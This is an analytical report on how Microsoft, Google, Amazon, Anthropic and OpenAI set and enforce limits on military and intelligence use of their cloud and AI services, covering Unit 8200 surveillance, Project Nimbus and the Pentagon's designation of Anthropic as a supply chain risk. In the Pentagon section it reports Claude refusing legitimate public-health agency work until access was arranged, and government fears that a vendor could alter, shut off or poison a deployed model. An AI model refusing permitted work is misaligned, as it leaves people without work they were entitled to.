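The second review relied on records that Microsoft already held, so much of the evidence was probably available in May. The first review may have missed this evidence because it focused on the wrong question. In announcing its results, Microsoft mainly addressed whether its technology had helped to harm people in Gaza. It said its terms of service banned harm and unlawful effects on individuals, but didn't mention mass surveillance. The Associated Press had already reported mass surveillance on Azure in February, so Microsoft had good reason to look for it.

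Another explanation is that some employees knew more than they told headquarters. After the August report, senior executives worried that staff in Israel might have concealed information during the first review, according to a Guardian report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure*. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel's use* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. An intelligence source said that executives at the Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to know exactly what the unit was storing, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out", because they knew it had run out of space for audio files.

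In May 2026 the head of Microsoft's Israeli office, Alon Haimovich, left the company. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* links his departure to an investigation into whether the office had been open with headquarters about the defence ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. Several managers responsible for governance also left, and Microsoft put the office under its French subsidiary. Globes relies largely on unnamed sources. Microsoft confirmed Haimovich's departure but declined to comment further.

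Blaming the Israeli office is convenient for Microsoft's headquarters and may explain only part of what happened. According to the leaked documents, Nadella called the partnership with the unit "critical" in 2021, and the engineers were in daily contact. Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Executives who approved a large storage project for an intelligence unit could have asked what the unit intended to store.

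### Journalists, employees and investors

Smith thanked The Guardian for its reporting and said that some of the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. A shareholder proposal published by IPJC (2026) cites this as proof that Microsoft's due diligence is ineffective. The proposal is right that Microsoft's own process had not found the problem, but it goes too far in claiming that Microsoft confirmed its cloud held mass surveillance data. The company confirmed only the use of storage and AI services.

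Microsoft employees were the first to campaign. Their concerns, together with press reports, led to the first review, which cleared the company. Later in May 2025, an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at Microsoft's annual conference, and the group No Azure for Apartheid kept up the protests. In August, journalists made more specific allegations, supported by internal documents, which led to the suspension. The journalists had relied on sources inside Microsoft and the army.

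Microsoft fired four employees who had taken part in protests in 2025, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a filing that urges shareholders to vote for the proposal. It argues that the firings could discourage staff from reporting abuses internally. Some of the protests went well beyond reporting a concern, since demonstrators entered Smith's office, but employees who saw colleagues fired may still fear losing their jobs if they report one.

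Investors have had less visible influence. In July 2025, sixty shareholders with $80 million of Microsoft stock asked the company to assess how well its due diligence detects misuse by customers. The proposal failed in December 2025 with just over 26% of the vote. A new version, from shareholders with more than $300 million of stock, was on the agenda for the annual meeting of 8 December 2026. Such an assessment would be useful if it counted how many cases of misuse Microsoft found itself and how many it learned of from the press.

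### The final findings and the new checks

Microsoft announced the end of the Covington inquiry on 4 June 2026. Its factual findings had not changed since September. The five-page summary lists five measures:

- a stricter review before Microsoft signs contracts related to national security;
- closer oversight of employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments;
- periodic reviews of how its policies apply when a project or a political situation changes;
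- more guidance for employees on acceptable uses;
- a channel through which employees can report concerns about technology, anonymously if they wish.

The review before signing is potentially the most valuable, because Microsoft can still refuse or limit the work then. The measure on security clearances addresses the problem that a clearance can oblige employees to keep a customer's secrets from their employer, so the people who best understand a project may be unable to warn anyone about it.

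None of the measures gives Microsoft a better view of what an existing customer is doing. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) notes that what the army stored is still unknown because nobody examined the data. Investor Advocates for Social Justice objected that the summary sets no deadlines, accepts no responsibility for harm and offers no remedy. The criticism is fair, because the summary contains nothing about compensation for people whose calls were collected, or even about how they could find out whether the unit had recorded them.

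Microsoft has a reasonable argument for not reading customers' files. Hospitals, newspapers and human rights groups also store confidential material on Azure, and they need to trust that Microsoft will not look at it. But the September decision shows that the company can learn a lot without reading files. For example, it could automatically flag any intelligence agency that stores thousands of terabytes of data and runs transcription and translation tools on it, then ask the agency to explain. A false explanation would at least give Microsoft clear grounds for suspending the service.

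### Complaints to data regulators

European supply chain laws mostly do not cover how customers use a company's products, so campaigners have turned to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. It allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which for Microsoft would be about $11 billion. The Irish regulator said in December 2025 that it was assessing the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' complaint about the phone calls.

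A year later, two more complaints concerned Al Munasseq, an app Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits to work, get medical care or visit family. On 7 December 2026 the campaign groups The Rights Forum and Eko asked the Dutch regulator to investigate Microsoft's role in hosting it, according to Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*. The groups say Microsoft's Dutch servers handle security and authentication for the app, which requires some permit holders to send a selfie with their location to prove they have returned to the West Bank. The Irish regulator was waiting for Microsoft's answers to a separate complaint about parts of the app hosted in Irish data centres.

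Microsoft said it would answer regulators' questions and that it does not monitor what customers run on its cloud "for data protection reasons". The campaigners thus rely mainly on privacy law, which is also the company's explanation for not having looked. These cases also depend on the servers being in the EU, and a customer can move its data out of the EU.

### Project Nimbus

Israel had anticipated such legal trouble when it chose its main cloud suppliers. In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud and AI services to the government, including the army. Microsoft also bid for the contract but lost. Google and Amazon agreed to build data centres inside Israel, which keeps government data away from foreign regulators.

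In October 2025 the journalists who had exposed the Unit 8200 project reported on leaked finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. According to their article in The Wire, *No restrictions and a secret wink*, the contract bars Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaks their own terms or the companies later change their policies. A company that restricted use would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israel may use any service as long as it doesn't break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. The ministry's analysis mentions no exception for violations of international law.

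The second demand concerned secret court orders. A foreign court may order a cloud company to hand over a customer's data and forbid it to tell the customer. The contract reportedly requires the company to alert Israel anyway, by paying it a sum in shekels based on the foreign country's dialling code. For an order from Italy, whose code is 39, the company would pay 3,900 shekels within 24 hours. If it could not reveal even the country, it would pay 100,000 shekels.

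Israeli officials feared that campaigners would use European laws to force the companies to stop serving Israel. A 2022 justice ministry opinion on the plan to put intelligence on foreign clouds noted that France and Germany required companies to check their supply chains for human rights abuses, and warned that courts might order companies to restrict services. The officials may have overestimated the danger, since these laws cover little of how customers use a product. But their fear still influenced the government's behaviour, by giving it a reason to seek a contract that would protect it from due diligence laws.

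Google and Amazon rejected parts of the report. Google said it was "false" to imply that it had been involved in anything illegal, but would not say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Amazon said it had no process for evading its confidentiality duties under court orders and no "visibility into" its customers' workloads. Israel's finance ministry called the suggestion that it compels companies to break the law "baseless". It also said the companies were under "stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests", which is consistent with the reported ban on suspension.

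### What Google expected

Google has repeatedly said that government ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. But according to The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024), a 63-page overview on the Israeli government's contracting website says that only a set of "Adjusted Terms of Service" applies. Israel keeps these terms confidential.

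Google's files help explain how both statements could be partly true. Israel agreed to the acceptable use policy, according to internal reports described in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). However, Google staff seem to have understood that policy as a ban on things like computer viruses and illegal images, and they saw little risk of a breach because the government "should not be posting harmful content itself". If Google's terms and the government's requirements conflicted, whichever favoured the customer would prevail.

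The files also show that Google recognised the danger before it signed. A report from January 2021 warned that customers might use its cloud for human rights violations, "including Israeli activity in the West Bank", and that Google would have "very limited visibility" into what they did. Google could not restrict which information the defence ministry and the security agency moved to the cloud. A later report said that Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years and that Google would have little opportunity to leave. Google estimated that an Israeli data centre could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to private companies.

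Google had hired BSR, a responsible-business consultancy, to assess the deal. BSR advised Google to withhold machine learning and AI tools from the Israeli military. In 2022 The Intercept reported that Google had made its full range of AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry.

Google says Nimbus is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work involving weapons or intelligence. The internal reports do describe Nimbus as covering unclassified work, with a separate contract planned for classified material. But they also describe a team of Israeli employees with security clearances who would receive government information they could not share with the rest of Google. Microsoft later reviewed how it handled security clearances, after its inquiry into Unit 8200. Google appears to have accepted a similar division of knowledge as a condition of the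 contract.

The reports would count against Google under the OECD's guidance if investigators ever linked Nimbus to a particular abuse, because the company could hardly deny foreseeing the risk. Much less is known about what Amazon expected.

### The right to suspend

The contracts gave the suppliers very different powers over a customer whose conduct raised similar concerns.

| | Microsoft | Google and Amazon under Nimbus |
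|---|---|---|
| Terms that apply | The company's standard terms | Terms adjusted for Israel, and confidential |
| Right to suspend for misuse | Yes, and Microsoft used it | Reportedly none |
| View of the customer's use | Business records; content closed by policy | "Very limited", according to Google; none, according to Amazon |
| Main location of the data | The Netherlands, with some in Ireland and Israel | Data centres in Israel |

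All three companies see little of how the army uses their services, so the more important difference is whether they have the right to suspend them. Once journalists had reported what the army was doing, Microsoft could act within weeks. If journalists exposed a similar project on Google's or Amazon's cloud, the company would apparently have to break its contract to stop it. Neither is known to have tried, so it is unknown whether Israel would enforce the penalties or how a court would treat the ban on suspending service.

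A supplier that keeps the right to suspend service can lose business. Google and Amazon beat Microsoft to the contract, reportedly in part because they were willing to give up that right. Globes reported in May 2026 that, according to unnamed estimates, Israeli defence units had moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google in recent months. It also reported that the ministry was expected to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale. A customer that fears suspension can choose a supplier that has promised never to suspend it, in which case displacement begins when the customer signs the contract, before there is any abuse to discover.

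The digital rights group EFF has asked Google and Amazon to commission and publish an independent assessment of Nimbus. An assessor would see as little of the army's use as the companies do, and would need Israel's permission to learn much more. Google was in its strongest position in early 2021, when it could still have followed BSR's advice and offered the army storage without the AI tools. It might have lost the contract, but it would not have needed to monitor or stop the army's use of those tools later.

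## Anthropic's two red lines and the Pentagon's response

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring Claude a supply chain risk, a finding that a product endangers defence systems, which excludes it from defence contracts. It issued separate designations under two laws, and different courts have since struck down one and upheld the other. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's limits ever stopped a particular surveillance programme or weapon, and Anthropic could not see whether the military was respecting them.

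### What Anthropic allowed and what it refused

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest public account of the terms. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through contractors' platforms. By January 2026 the usage policy for this work was less restrictive than the one for ordinary customers, and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations.

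The policy always prohibited two uses, "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare", which were Anthropic's red lines. News reports usually describe the second red line as a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision.

For about two years the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

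### From the January memo to the ban

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines.

On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the provider's policy prohibits it.

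Meanwhile, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was exchanging draft terms with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised them, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later noted that the second threat implied Claude was essential to national security.

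Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said that some uses were beyond what current technology could do safely and reliably, and that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised this wider ban.

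The formal determinations are dated 3 March. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received a notice on 4 March but did not receive one of the determinations until 19 March. Days after the designations, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days.

Michael wrote the memorandum justifying the designation, which was dated 2 March and called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

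### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that companies should not decide how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Trump wrote that those decisions belong to the commander-in-chief and the officials he appoints. On this view, the law already limits what the military may do, and a company that adds its own prohibitions replaces the judgement of elected leaders with that of its executives.

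Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that when missions depend on an AI supplier, the supplier creates uncertainty for commanders if it reserves control over lawful uses.

As an example of this uncertainty, Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. An offer to make exceptions is more flexible than a flat ban, but it may have alarmed the Pentagon more than it reassured it, because an officer facing a missile attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone.

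The government also argued that Claude might fail at a critical moment. According to Lawfare, the government feared that Anthropic had built undisclosed guardrails into its products to reflect the company's own view of morality. Models do refuse legitimate work, as in 2025, when the standard commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access.

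But any model trained to refuse requests carries this risk. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but said that it could not trust Anthropic in particular. The argument about a veto is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but a much weaker reason to declare a company a security risk. The Pentagon replied that ending its own purchases would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' products. Lin answered that Michael's memorandum did not mention this problem and that ordinary procurement rules appear to deal with it.

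### Anthropic's case

Anthropic justified its limit on lethal autonomous warfare by saying that Claude could not yet carry it out reliably and that mistakes could have grave consequences. On surveillance, it argued that AI changes what the government can do to Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". It also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

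Suppose an agency lawfully holds billions of public posts, purchase records and location records. Its analysts can read only a small fraction, so they concentrate on people they already suspect. An AI model could read everything and write a profile of every person in the files. The agency might break no law by doing this, because lawmakers assumed that nobody could. A contract that allowed "any lawful use" would therefore allow it.

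The case for the weapons limit should weaken as models improve. Anthropic's policy describes the restricted uses as ones for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready", so the company could lift the limit once tests showed the model was good enough. Better models make the surveillance problem worse, and solving it would require new legislation.

The Pentagon can answer the point about reliability by saying that it tests the models itself. Before approving a new version of Claude, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it on prompts that resemble real tasks. Amodei wrote in January that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail, not from "second-guessing" the military's expertise. Anthropic probably knows more about the model's weaknesses than the military, which knows more about the conditions of combat, so a joint test would have been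 more informative than either side's assurances.

The surveillance limit is also open to a democratic objection. If the law is out of date, Congress should change it, and nobody voted for a company to fill the gap by contract. Anthropic could reply that it was only declining to sell something, and that a contract term does not stop Congress from passing a law.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws under which challenges go to different courts. *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* (Beck, 2026) summarises the California complaint, which alleged retaliation for protected speech, a lack of due process and a failure to follow the procedure Congress had set.

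| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Dates from | 2010 | 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | "Sabotage" or "otherwise subvert" a system | Includes "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function |
| Court | District court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful, 25 September, by 2-1 |

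On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending the Section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. The National Review opinion piece *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* says the administration reportedly let employees and contractors keep using Claude.

The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The court said the case raised "novel and difficult questions", but it would not lightly override the Pentagon during an active military conflict when the competing harm was a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

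In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules. Hegseth never explained to Congress which milder measures he had considered. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence but came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

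The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result a month later in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the main passages. The majority held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive, because its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, so it can manipulate how the product works.

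Anthropic could not alter a version of Claude already in use, but this did not help its case. The court said the Pentagon needs new versions and "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The judges also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. They held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless because Anthropic later presented its objections to the Pentagon, which rejected them.

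Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts because the law lists it alongside verbs such as "sabotage". In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

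The two rulings on the meaning of "supply chain risk" can both stand because the laws use different words. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition. But the courts disagreed over why the Pentagon acted. Lin found it was retaliating for Anthropic's speech, while the majority found it was responding to the refusal of a contract term.

There is evidence for both explanations. On 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic if it rejected the term, which supports the majority. But Anthropic had already aired its views in the press by then, and Michael's memorandum explicitly states that its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" helped to raise the risk. A private refusal might have led to the same result, but the memorandum makes that hard to establish.

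The majority's reading could affect every AI company that limits what its models will do, because it appears to treat training a model to refuse lawful military requests as manipulation, even if the company does it openly. On a classified network, that training may be the only technical control a maker has left. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

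Technology companies share this worry. The industry association CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the decision troubling and says it increases uncertainty for contractors. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words point to different threats.

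On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In the California case, Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

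### What Anthropic could see and stop

Anthropic gave the district court more evidence for its claim that it cannot see or change how Claude works on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the government offered nothing to rebut it. Anthropic also cannot shut down a deployed model. Claude Gov includes a tool that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything.

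The government changed its argument as this evidence emerged. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude.

The same evidence shows that Anthropic could not enforce its red lines. Lin described the usage policy as a purely contractual limit. If an officer had used Claude to profile thousands of Americans, Anthropic would have learned of it only if somebody told the company or the press.

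The capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026 shows how little Anthropic could learn for itself. According to Bot Mutiny, press reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software contractor, about the role of its technology in the raid. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Lin noted that the record did not show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or whether Claude could do the job. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to this use of Claude.

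It is unclear what Anthropic knew about the raid, or when. It cannot have found out by monitoring Claude, because it could not see the prompts. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that it knew in advance or tried to intervene.

The Pentagon nevertheless counted the executive's question against the company. Michael wrote that the question "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Asking is a basic part of due diligence, and a supplier with no access to the system has few other ways to learn about misuse. If the Pentagon can treat a question to a contractor as evidence of a security risk, other suppliers have a reason not to ask.

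US forces have also used AI in the conflict with Iran. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military says humans make the final decisions. If so, this use would not have crossed the red line on autonomous warfare, even if the tools included Claude. On the known facts, the Maduro raid would not have crossed either line, because it targeted a foreign leader and nobody has reported that Claude attacked anyone on its own.

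Claude Gov keeps some of the commercial model's safeguards, so Claude's training might have blocked a prohibited request without Anthropic's knowledge. But Anthropic also adapted its models to this customer. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, a commentary on the case, cites a sworn statement that the company fine-tuned one Claude model to match the classified environment. Lin's order describes refusals only at the public health agency, and Anthropic treated them as a fault to correct.

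The contract itself may have had some effect. A Pentagon lawyer who read the terms could have rejected a surveillance plan without the public ever learning of it. The Pentagon's effort to remove the terms also suggests that it expected them to constrain it in some future case, although it may have objected purely on principle. The evidence shows that Anthropic refused to sign a contract term, but not that the Pentagon attempted either prohibited use or that Anthropic prevented one.

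### The people the limits left out

The limits can also be criticised as too narrow. The surveillance limit protects only Americans, so it would not stop the Pentagon from using Claude to search the phone calls of an entire foreign population, much as Unit 8200 reportedly did with Palestinians' calls. Microsoft's terms, by contrast, protect civilians of any nationality. Anthropic's policy restricted some other kinds of intelligence collection, but the company was prepared to give up most of its remaining restrictions in the negotiations.

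Anthropic argued that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. That reasoning does not justify a red line that protects only Americans, because US law protects foreigners abroad even less.

The practical defence is that intelligence agencies exist largely to spy on foreigners, and a company that prohibited this could hardly sell to them. But Anthropic could, for example, have let the military use Claude on the communications of particular foreign suspects while prohibiting its use to collect and analyse a whole population's calls.

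The weapons limit also leaves out many people whom AI might endanger, because it applies only to warfare without a human decision. If a model lists targets and an officer approves each name after a few seconds, a human has decided, but the officer may not have had time to notice a mistake. The amount of human judgement could matter more to civilians near a target than whether the weapon was formally autonomous, but Lin's order does not specify how much Anthropic's terms required.

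### The cost of refusing

Anthropic told the district court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50% to 100%. It estimated that its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". That loss would be at least ten times the value of the two-year Pentagon agreement.

The loss would have been so large because other customers were frightened too. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic to express fear or confusion about the government's actions. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no part in the dispute.

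The size of Anthropic's losses is less certain. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters. The government pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave these reports little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company by then. Anthropic could also have grown quickly while losing contracts it would otherwise have won.

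The legal restrictions are narrower than Hegseth's original announcement. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told Lin that under the Section 3252 designation, contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even as a general tool for writing software for military systems. Lin has since struck down that designation and the ban across all agencies. The surviving designation still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's information systems, whether the Pentagon or a contractor installs it.

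Parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's products. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model it offered to selected organisations for cyber defence. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. Lin took the government's interest in Mythos as evidence that it did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur.

This demand did not give Anthropic enough leverage to keep its limits, because the Pentagon could turn to the few other companies that make such models. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and other suppliers also signed. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that, as of 11 September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October. Replacing Claude would then have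 taken about seven months, and Anthropic's two limits do not bind the replacement models.

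## OpenAI, Google and the other Pentagon suppliers: what their written limits can enforce

OpenAI, Google and six other companies have agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks on terms that allow any lawful use. OpenAI and Google say they still rule out mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. But the terms known publicly mostly let the Pentagon decide what those limits mean, and a company that disagreed would have no quick remedy. OpenAI also runs filters that could block a prohibited request, which gives it more control than a contract alone. There is no public evidence that any of these suppliers has blocked or reported a prohibited use.

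### OpenAI's original terms

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted the next day, lists three red lines: its technology may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The post also quotes part of the contract, and the quoted clauses are narrower than the red lines.

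The main clause lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". The other clauses make exceptions to this permission or restate existing law.

Under the weapons clause, the system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a congressional researcher's view that the directive does not require manual human control. A person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. The Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war (Warren, 2026). The clause applies only where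 some rule requires human control, and it is hard to find one that clearly does.

Similarly, the clause on high-stakes decisions reserves a decision for a person only if existing rules already require a person's approval.

On surveillance, the contract refers to the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, two intelligence laws, a presidential order and Pentagon directives. It also prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The published text does not define "unconstrained", so the Pentagon could argue that the contract allows a programme with some internal controls, such as a supervisor's approval for each search.

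OpenAI says the contract refers to these laws and policies "as they exist today", so that later changes cannot loosen the limits. However, the published text gives a date for only one policy, the January 2023 version of the directive. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days. If the new version is looser and OpenAI's reading is correct, the Pentagon would have to keep applying the 2023 rules to OpenAI's models.

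### The March amendment

The deal drew an immediate backlash. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and a boycott helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the deal was "rushed". On 2 March OpenAI announced another term: "Consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. A second sentence extends the ban to deliberate tracking with personal data that the government has bought.

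The wording on purchased data is an improvement, because bulk purchases let an agency study Americans without a warrant. OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement, but that promise is not in the contract language OpenAI published.

In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), a specialist in procurement law, examines the two phrases that could weaken the ban and argues that "intentionally" makes compliance depend on how the Pentagon describes a task rather than on what the task does. For example, an analyst might ask the model to search purchased phone locations for everyone who visited a foreign arms dealer. If the answer included the names and home addresses of forty Americans, the Pentagon could call that information incidental because the analyst was looking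 for the dealer's foreign contacts. A definition of "domestic surveillance" that covered foreseeable by-products would close this gap, but OpenAI has not published one.

"Consistent with applicable laws" could be a reminder that the law applies, or it could mean that the ban covers only what the law already forbids. Tillipman favours the second reading, because the rest of the contract also defines its limits by reference to existing law. But on that reading the sentence about purchased data would add almost nothing, since the government may often lawfully buy such data. Courts usually prefer an interpretation that gives every part of a contract some effect. OpenAI would therefore have a respectable argument for the first reading, though it might never get to make that argument in court.

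### What the company can do after a breach

When an officer types a request, the Pentagon decides whether it is lawful, and OpenAI can object only afterwards. What happens after an objection depends on the type of contract. Most federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules, but "other transaction" agreements, which the Pentagon often uses for prototypes, are not subject to it.

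| | Ordinary federal contract | Other transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Standard clauses, plus what the parties add | Whatever the parties negotiate, within federal law |
| Procedure for disputes | The Contract Disputes Act | Only what the agreement provides |
| During a dispute | The company must usually keep working | Depends on the agreement |
| Remedy | Usually money, after the event | Depends on the agreement |

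OpenAI has not said which type of agreement it signed. It is probably an other transaction, because the February deal expanded a prototype agreement from July 2025, and Anthropic's agreement under the same programme was an other transaction. In that case, OpenAI's rights depend on clauses that nobody outside the deal has seen. Those rights could be stronger than the ordinary ones, for example by letting the company stop work during a dispute, or OpenAI could have hardly any.

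OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. But termination would come after the misuse, and it would also end lawful uses of the technology. OpenAI might also be unable to terminate. According to a Washington Post report cited by Tillipman, the administration was ready to use "government powers" to keep Claude running if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was available.

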